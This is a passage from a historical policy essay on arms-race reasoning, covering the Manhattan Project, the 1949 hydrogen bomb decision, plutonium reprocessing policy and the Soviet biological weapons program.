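Frisch and Peierls got a quicker response in Britain. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) recounts how their memorandum of March 1940 led to the British wartime programme, which later merged with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. They argued for starting production at once because shelters would not work and a counter-threat would take months to build. Their conclusion follows fairly well if one assumes that Germany has the bomb or will have it, but that assumption is the part of the argument with the least evidence. Frisch and Peierls thought it would be difficult to check, because a plant for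 separating uranium could be too small to attract attention. They suggested looking for activity at the uranium mines under German control, mainly in Czechoslovakia, and for German purchases of uranium abroad.

However, the argument holds even if the assumption has only a modest chance of being true. In the numerical example where being the only side without the technology is worth −4, a side should build if it thinks the chance that its rival is building is greater than one in six. In March 1940 it would have been hard to put the chance of a German bomb programme below that, since Germany had excellent physicists and the two countries were at war.

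Frisch and Peierls also greatly underestimated how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, a bomb would need. They estimated about 600 grams, while the modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society. This error, a factor of more than 70, made a bomb seem quicker to build and easier to hide than it was. With the right figure, a German bomb would have looked less likely. But a British bomb would also have taken longer to build, which makes it riskier to wait for proof.

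They did say that their one real uncertainty was the critical size, and proposed separating a small amount of uranium straight away to determine it. A government could have accepted that proposal without committing itself to building a bomb.

### What Germany was doing

German scientists were trying to build a reactor, in which a controlled chain reaction can run. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard.

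Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They gave up on graphite and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist, a historian of classification quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), similarly thought the German effort might have been significantly different.

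This is good evidence that withholding a result can slow a rival down. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because the Columbia group kept working, following its rival without helping it.

The graphite error was probably not decisive by itself. In June 1942 the German leadership considered a full-scale bomb programme and decided against it. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of raw materials and labour, and needed both for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the principal scientist on the project, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A working graphite reactor might have shortened the time estimate, but it would not have solved the labour shortage.

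Germany stayed out of the race because of cost and timing, and none of the three reasons had to do with whether Britain or America was building a bomb. Premise 1, that someone will pursue the technology, was therefore false for the one country the physicists feared.

Late in 1944, the Allies obtained firm evidence that the Germans had no large-scale bomb project. An American intelligence mission called Alsos gathered it in Strasbourg, according to The New York Review of Books.

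### When the belief stopped being reasonable

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb as an example of a mistaken race. They argue that the Manhattan Project did not need to deter Hitler and did not do so, and that it instead brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Their other main example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, when the United States had about forty.

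One reader of Belfield's longer essay on the subject objected that this was hindsight bias. The reader argued that in 1940 a murderous government might have been the first to get the bomb, and that under such uncertainty people should weigh the possible outcomes rather than default to scepticism. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew at the time, and he and Ruhl say the same of the scientists' position in 1942. So nobody in this dispute thinks Frisch and Peierls should have assumed Germany would fail.

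Belfield and Ruhl still have a good claim about information. The belief in a German race was false from June 1942, and the Manhattan Project kept growing for more than two years after that. Better intelligence in that period would have been very valuable, since the project's cost peaked at 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

Some evidence was available without spies. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, reasoned that if the work was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. In an extract from his memoir, *Rotblat Account*, he dates this thought to 1944. But in an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said he had kept working because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut.

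The belief was therefore reasonable in 1940 and still defensible in 1942. By 1944 it depended on there being an unknown shortcut. After Strasbourg it had no good support, and after Germany surrendered in May 1945 it was irrelevant.

Belfield also estimates, more boldly, that the scientists brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. This assumes that the United States would not have paid for a crash programme in peacetime, which is plausible but impossible to check. Two mistaken races also do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. When another reader raised this point, Belfield replied that he had meant to tell cautionary tales and had not tried to measure how common such mistakes are. He also mentions a case in which a government underestimated its rival. The United States expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build a bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949,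 four years after the war.

### Silence as a signal

American physicists succeeded in imposing secrecy on themselves in the summer of 1940. In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that reported the first step towards making plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before publication. The committee passed the harmless ones and held back the rest, without government involvement. Mark and Scher quote Fermi, who had once found the idea absurd, as later pointing out that physicists, not generals, had started the secrecy. The *Physical Review* did not publish the withheld papers until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

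In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Two years later Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913") describes how he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union build one.

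Flerov was right, though silence can have more than one explanation. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes an account in which the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. But he adds that the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans another good reason not to respond.

The influence of Flerov's letter is hard to judge. On 28 September 1942 the Soviet State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. The Wilson Center attributes the small programme that followed to two influences on Stalin: his own scientists and intelligence reports about the secret British and American work. According to Scientific Russia, the army released Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence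 had confirmed his suspicion.

Soviet scientists had also proposed military work before anyone noticed the silence. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the government to organise research on atomic energy for military purposes. He based his case on recent papers, most published abroad. Open publication had given him the idea, as it had prompted the letters to the German authorities in 1939.

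Espionage was probably the more important cause overall. Missing articles can suggest that a programme exists, but they don't show how to build a bomb. Documents that the Russian intelligence service released in 1992 show that its wartime agents obtained an extraordinary amount of detail, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998). The collection, *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (1992), includes material from Anatoly Yatskov, an intelligence officer who helped run the channel between Los Alamos and the main Soviet nuclear laboratory. Flerov's letter may have helped start the Soviet programme, but it can't explain how fast the programme succeeded. Belfield credits espionage with the programme's speed after the war.

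Stalin did not act as if he had no choice, either. He knew far more about the American programme than Roosevelt knew about the German one, yet in September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet work, was still pleading for more support. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival, and the country building the bomb was its ally. The Soviet effort was modest even though the American programme was real, unlike the imagined German one that had led to the Manhattan Project.

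Still, the Soviet case counts against premise 5, that following does not provoke others enough to cancel its benefits. The Manhattan Project began as a response to a German programme that achieved little, but it gave the Soviet Union a serious programme to respond to, and Soviet spies stole some of its designs.

### Why nearly everyone stayed

Rotblat was a reluctant follower. When he first thought of a bomb in 1939, his reflex was to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", as he wrote in an article quoted by The Independent. He feared that somebody would build it, but it did not occur to him that he would. He showed his calculations to his former teacher in Warsaw, who said that he would never do such work himself but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*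 reproduces his statement that Germany's conquest of Poland overcame his scruples. He convinced himself that the only way to stop the Germans using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. Miller (2005) quotes him as saying that he never envisaged using it, even against Germany.

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying to hold down the German army, but he stayed. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, and asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of the file was invented. He still had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was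 leaving, and to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

He seems to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. From conversations before and long after his departure, he gathered several explanations for why others had stayed:

- Most often, they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and wanted to put off any debate about using the bomb until after the first test.
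- Some believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.
- The majority, in his view, had no moral scruples and were happy to let others decide what to do with their work.

This is one man's account, written forty years later, and he was not a neutral judge of the people who made the opposite choice. The last explanation in particular is his own opinion of them. But the others are believable, and none of them involves a rival's bomb. Japan had no serious nuclear programme, so the scientists who wanted to end the war in the Pacific had found a new use for the weapon and were no longer responding to the threat of a rival's bomb.

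Secrecy excuses some of the scientists. Groves presumably passed the news about Germany to James Chadwick, the senior British scientist on the project, who told Rotblat, so others may have heard much later or not at all. That excuse no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, but work at the laboratory continued.

A reluctant follower should stop, or at least slow down, when its rival drops out. Rotblat left the project, though only once he was nearly certain that Germany had dropped out. The government neither stopped nor slowed down, which fits Groves's remark about the Soviets. The remaining scientists are harder to classify, because many had sincerely joined to forestall Hitler. Fear of Germany explains why they started but not why they finished, and the law does not explain why a programme continues after the original reason for it is gone.

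Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the bomb would be used. At the project's Chicago laboratory, a committee under the physicist James Franck considered the consequences of using it against civilians, and sent its conclusions, known as the Franck Report, to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, in June 1945. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition organised by Szilard, asking that the United States use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. They reminded him that the bomb's original purpose had been defence against the Nazis, and warned that uncontrolled possession of such weapons by rival powers would put American cities in constant danger of sudden annihilation.

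Belfield writes that James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, kept the petition from reaching Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Both the report and the petition dealt with how to use a bomb that was nearly finished. The scientists had the most power over whether the bomb would exist while the project still needed them, and by the summer of 1945 it hardly did.

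## Expecting restraint to go unmatched: the hydrogen bomb and plutonium reprocessing

In 1949, when nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, some of the physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb advised the American government not to try. Their opponents relied on premise 2 of the argument for following, that American restraint would not change what the Soviet Union did.

### The advisers' report of October 1949

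In a hydrogen bomb, which Americans then called the "super", an atomic explosion would heat deuterium until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the weapon's power was what an aircraft or ship could carry.

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, soon urged his colleagues to work intensively on the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

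They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight hoped that the world could avoid it, but their restraint applied only to this weapon. They recommended more atomic weapons for the battlefield and supported a planned test of "boosting", in which a little fusion makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, signed a majority annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced". The six thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that building an American super would not deter the Russians from building their own, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the United States could set an example that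 might limit the totality of war.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments would very probably detect another country's test. If a country broke the pledge, America would still have its atomic bombs.

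The majority therefore wanted unconditional restraint, and Fermi and Rabi wanted something closer to conditional restraint, which holds only while others are seen to keep it. Fermi and Rabi didn't say in their annex what should happen if Moscow refused, but the committee wrote in its main report that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. The majority may have been less absolute than it sounded. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security hearing that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. When the lawyer read him the annex, he conceded that it opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

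The majority's argument about retaliation was much stronger than its argument about setting an example. If the United States could answer a Soviet super with atomic bombs, then being the only side without a super would matter little, and premise 3 failed whatever the Russians did. The argument about setting an example needed some reason to think that Stalin would follow it. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason.

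### The case for building

The physicist Edward Teller had advocated the super since the early 1940s, long before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Teller, Strauss and their allies argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build the super, so forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power. They also saw no moral difference between the super and any other weapon.

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that if the United States gave up the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union could easily become its only owner. He doubted that a "government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds. He thought the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, and that reversing it during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent. That risk is a drawback of public promises. But Strauss also believed that America should be as fully armed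 as any possible enemy, and that principle would justify building almost any weapon.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) stated two of the law's premises almost word for word. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to (premise 3), and that an American decision not to develop it "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere" (premise 2). They offered no evidence for premise 2, and they had reasons to want the bomb even if no rival had it, such as the flexibility it would add to their war plans.

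The commissioners split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman, sent their views to Truman in a memorandum on 9 November (Lilienthal 1949, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). Even the two who favoured building it, Strauss and Gordon Dean, proposed first approaching Moscow through secret diplomatic channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction. Henry Smyth, who opposed building it, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

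Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. They gave him their recommendation in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

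Truman asked about what the Russians could do. Nobody in the meeting seems to have asked whether they would do it regardless of what America did, which is what Premise 2 is about.

### What each side tested

People often date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to August 1953, nine months after the American one. The dates look different if one separates true superbombs, in which a small atomic explosion ignites a fusion explosion of any size, from large atomic bombs with some fusion in them. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, gives this sequence:

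| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true superbomb: 10 megatons, but with liquid fuel that made it impractical as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", an atomic bomb without fusion: 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", which used some fusion: a few hundred kilotons, probably less than King |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a superbomb that an aircraft could carry: 15 megatons |
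| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet superbomb: a few megatons |

The Soviet Union was therefore three years behind the first American superbomb, and 20 months behind Bravo, the first practical one. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also treats the 1953 device as a boosted atomic bomb and rejects the usual claim that the device shows Truman decided just in time.

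### Could the United States have waited?

York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he knew how long bombs took to design. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and asked how much danger that would have caused.

In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests Joe 4 in August 1953 and a superbomb in November 1955, and the United States starts a crash programme after detecting Joe 4. He estimated that the United States would then have tested a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956, at about the same time as the Soviet Union. A few months either way would hardly have mattered, because going from a prototype to a large stockpile typically takes several years. Meanwhile, the United States would have had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, as well as the half-megaton King bomb.

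York thought the Soviet superbomb would more likely have come later, in 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and York thought its fallout may have given them clues about that design. Without Mike they would have had neither. In that case, American restraint would have slowed the Soviets even though they made no attempt to hold back. Premise 2 is then false in the sense that matters for safety, and premise 5 is doubtful too, because testing Mike would have sped the Soviets up.

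York based his worst case on the dates of actual tests, while the later Soviet date is more of a guess about what Soviet scientists learned from Mike. His American dates are also questionable. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key idea for the superbomb while physicists were finishing the calculations for George, a 1951 test. York himself describes George as a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb, not as part of the earlier boosting programme. A United States that had renounced the superbomb might therefore not have held that test, and nobody can say when the idea would have come without it. York would presumably reply that the crash programme of 1953 would have had faster computers, results from the boosting test and wider support.

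Bundy found York persuasive on the technology but not on the politics. He thought any president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb would have suffered terrible political damage once the Soviet Union appeared to have it. Truman had two options in front of him, to renounce the bomb unilaterally or to build it as fast as possible, and Bundy therefore judged that he was right to build it.

Bundy complained that the two governments had a third option, which was to agree not to test thermonuclear weapons. Nobody could be sure of having a working weapon without a test, and the United States could detect a Soviet test from outside the country, as it had in 1949. Such a ban needed no inspectors, whom Stalin would never have admitted, and it would have allowed theoretical work to continue. But it could have prevented the weapon only if the governments agreed to it before the first test.

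Bundy based this on the records of the American decision, which show that nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate on their annex and that nobody studied a test ban. Oppenheimer apparently understood the idea but warned the diplomat George Kennan that the government would take too long to agree on anything weaker than its existing plan for international control. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, pressed privately in 1952 to delay the first test, but by then Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum.

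Bundy somewhat overstates how little information Truman had. In his memorandum of 9 November, Lilienthal told the president that two advisers wanted American restraint to depend on a Soviet pledge, that two commissioners wanted secret talks, and that the United States believed it could detect the first Soviet test. The memorandum contained all the elements of a test ban, though nobody had combined them.

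Bundy acknowledged that American records cannot show whether Stalin would have agreed. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas were the basis of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was sure Stalin would not have. In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that the Soviet leadership would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pushed ahead in both cases. According to *Sakharov's H-bomb*, he also dismissed the idea of an agreement like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed.

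The early history of the Soviet programme supports him. A biographical site, sakharov.space, dates the group that recruited him to June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision, so the Soviet work cannot have started in response to it, although a small theory group is much less than a crash programme. Sakharov's own motives also fit the law. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* notes that, like his American counterparts, he justified his work by the danger of the other country having a monopoly. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he later called his position in those years practically a mirror image of Teller's.

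Sakharov knew the mood inside the programme, but as a young physicist he took no part in Stalin's decisions. His judgement is also about Stalin, who died in March 1953. York thought the best result of American restraint would have been a delay until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control. He thought they would then have had a much less than even chance of dealing with the superbomb successfully.

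Sakharov's view greatly weakens the majority's hope of setting an example. It weakens Fermi and Rabi's proposal less, because that proposal depended on detection rather than on Stalin's goodwill. If Stalin had refused the pledge, the United States could have started work a few months later than it did. If he had accepted and cheated, his first test would have revealed it, and on York's dates the United States could have caught up before he gained an advantage. The attempt would probably have failed, but it would have done little harm and would have tested premise 2, which the Joint Chiefs simply asserted.

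### Why separating plutonium is dual-use

The second decision concerned plutonium reprocessing, a civilian technology. When a nuclear reactor burns uranium, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which makes up about 1% of the used, or "spent", fuel. Reprocessing means dissolving this fuel in acid and separating out the plutonium and the leftover uranium. A power company can then make them into new fuel, which seemed attractive in the 1970s because many governments expected uranium to run short.

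A government can also put the plutonium in a bomb. While the plutonium is in the spent fuel, intense radiation from the other waste makes it very hard to steal or use. Once a plant has separated it, a country with the right expertise could turn it into a weapon within weeks. A large power reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so one reactor makes enough for about 25 bombs a year. Plutonium from power reactors is less convenient for weapons than plutonium made for the purpose, but it can still explode.

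It is hard to tell peaceful reprocessing from military reprocessing. Inspectors can check whether plutonium is missing from a plant, but they cannot tell what the owner will want to do with the plutonium in ten years.

India showed the problem in May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had separated the plutonium in a plant that it justified as part of its nuclear power programme.

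### The American decisions of 1976 and 1977

President Ford announced in October 1976 that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as an inevitable part of nuclear power. He said it should go ahead only if there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. He also asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, which left a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, without a purpose.

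The United States could have used commercial reprocessing, and it held back partly in the hope that others would follow. But Carter said at the time that he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain and West Germany, which already had reprocessing plants and needed the fuel more. The United States also went on separating plutonium for its own weapons, which made its example less impressive.

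France continued reprocessing and expanded its plant at La Hague, which took in foreign fuel as well as its own. Britain approved a large new plant at Sellafield in 1978 and opened it in 1994. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel from the United States, and in September 1977 it negotiated permission to run its plant at Tokai under limits. It later began building a much larger one at Rokkasho.

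South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing reprocessing under American pressure. South Korea had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but cancelled the deal in January 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold support for its nuclear power programme and put their wider relationship in doubt. Taiwan promised in 1976 not to reprocess, but in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear official had defected to the United States, Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb.

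President Reagan lifted Carter's ban in 1981, but American companies did not resume commercial reprocessing, because fresh uranium was cheaper. Britain closed its large plant in 2018 and its last one in 2022, after running out of profitable work for them. It was left with about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, and in January 2025 the government decided to turn its stock into a stable waste form instead of fuel. Japan began building its Rokkasho plant in 1993 and had not finished it by August 2024, when the owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027. France announced plans in 2024 to extend the life of its La Hague site and build new plants. Russia and India also reprocess, and China has been building larger plants.

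The United States has since moved away from Carter's position. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to prepare recommendations on recycling spent fuel, and private companies have proposed recycling plants. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to civil reprocessing in South Korea, which it had forced to give up the technology almost fifty years earlier.

### Example, pressure and interest

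Leading by example has the weakest record of the three. No government tried it with the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov's testimony suggests that it would have failed with Stalin. The United States tried it with reprocessing, but France, Britain and Japan carried on. The best evidence in its favour is that France announced in December 1976 that it would stop selling reprocessing plants abroad, and West Germany followed in 1977. But the United States had been pressing both governments over particular sales, so its example was not the only cause. Ending exports was also a much smaller sacrifice for them than closing their own plants would have been.

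Pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan because both depended on the United States for reactors, nuclear fuel and military protection. South Korea cannot have been following the American example, since it cancelled its plant months before Ford's announcement. American abstention may still have made later demands easier to defend. But the United States never had this kind of leverage over the Soviet Union, and it had much less over Japan, a valued ally with a plant ready to run.

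American companies stayed out of reprocessing after 1981, and Britain eventually stopped, because it was no longer profitable. Neither was matching anyone's restraint, so their decisions did not depend on trust. The Soviet Union had no such reason to give up the super, so an agreement would have had to supply one, namely that its own restraint would keep the weapon out of American hands. The United States had a similar reason to accept restraint. Lilienthal's memorandum warned that the United States might be more vulnerable to a super than the Soviet Union, because an enemy could deliver one of unlimited size by ship.

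## Telling defence from attack: biological weapons research

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. President Nixon announced that the country would never use germs in war, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its biological research to defensive measures such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Soviet Union then greatly enlarged its programme and hid it for two decades. This seems to strongly support premise 2, that restraint will not change what a rival does.

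### Why the United States stopped

Military planners had found little use for biological weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, the weather affects where they go, and an epidemic can spread back to the side that started it. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few germs as a deterrent. Nixon replied that if somebody used germs on America, "we'll nuke 'em".

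Biological weapons are also much cheaper than nuclear ones. American research risked showing poorer countries how to make a weapon that could kill on a similar scale, and the United States had more to lose than to gain if such weapons spread. Public opinion mattered too. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Those are all chemical agents, but renouncing biological weapons was a way to answer the criticism without giving up much.

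Nixon thought the United States would be hardly worse off if only the Soviet Union had biological weapons than if both countries had them, so he could give them up without trusting Moscow. The majority of Oppenheimer's committee had made the same argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman rejected it.

### A ban without inspectors

According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain had already ended its own offensive programme without announcing it, perhaps in the late 1950s. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

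The convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins, except in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same flask of germs can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

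According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed both on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Historians disagree about how much inspection the draft provided for, but the final text left members free to study dangerous germs, with nobody to check why.

The Soviet programme dated from 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a huge expansion. The new work used genetic engineering, then very new, to make germs better suited to war. Much of it took place under Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover.

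Kenneth Alibek, who defected in 1992, told Congress that as Biopreparat's first deputy director he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* questioned his reliability on later matters and noted that he sought to profit from fear of bioterrorism. But it also reported that officials still valued his account of the Soviet programme, and other former insiders support the outline of that account.

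The first defector, an institute director named Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) presents internal records of Soviet leaders debating the cover-up.

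Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. That September his deputy foreign minister told reporters that the offensive work had run from 1946 until March 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to saying that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded

The Soviet military's records remain closed, so historians depend mainly on interviews with scientists who had no access to top-level decisions. Zilinskas (2016) used such interviews in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* to identify two main promoters of the expansion. One was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme, which some of his colleagues considered useless. The other was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

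Soviet biology was far behind the West's. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state suppressed the field until 1964. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He appears to have argued that the American military was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. Former scientists credited him with saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal, but several of the scientists also said Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons.

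If they were right, Ovchinnikov was trying to keep up scientifically but described this as matching a military rival. He feared for the standing of Soviet science, and a military rival was the best argument for funding it. People can therefore use the law to seek funding, and a government told "they are doing it, so we must" should ask who would receive the money.

Many Soviet officials probably believed that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret Soviet programme that the United States was developing biological weapons and that their country had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence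 officers must have known this was untrue, but they did not necessarily tell others.

Soviet officials could explain away the closed buildings by claiming that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies, which no tour of a former weapons plant could disprove.

American agencies made the problem worse. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed false information about American chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year.

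The effect of the false reports is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that the reports may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews, they had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The Soviet documents he obtained, from 1986 to 1992, never mention them. Both conclusions could be right if the false reports enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

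Soviet readers could also misunderstand what Americans published openly. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would nearly always have meant that the state approved of the idea. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov saw the article and read it that way. Soviet officers may have inferred an American germ programme from it, thirty years after Flerov inferred an American bomb programme from the absence of published articles in 1942.

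The Soviet Union expanded its programme faster after the United States stopped, as the invitation reading predicts. Zilinskas suggests that American restraint may have encouraged this because the General Staff would have valued weapons that its enemies did not know about and had not prepared for. But officials who believed that the Americans had a secret programme could not also have been taking advantage of their absence. At most, some officials saw an advantage in American restraint while others feared a secret American programme.

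Another explanation for the timing is that genetic engineering was becoming possible in those years. If the United States had continued its programme, Ovchinnikov could have made his case even more easily. Zilinskas also suggests that Nixon's decision may have encouraged the Soviet officials who thought biological weapons were pointless. American restraint therefore probably did not cause the expansion, though it did not prevent it.

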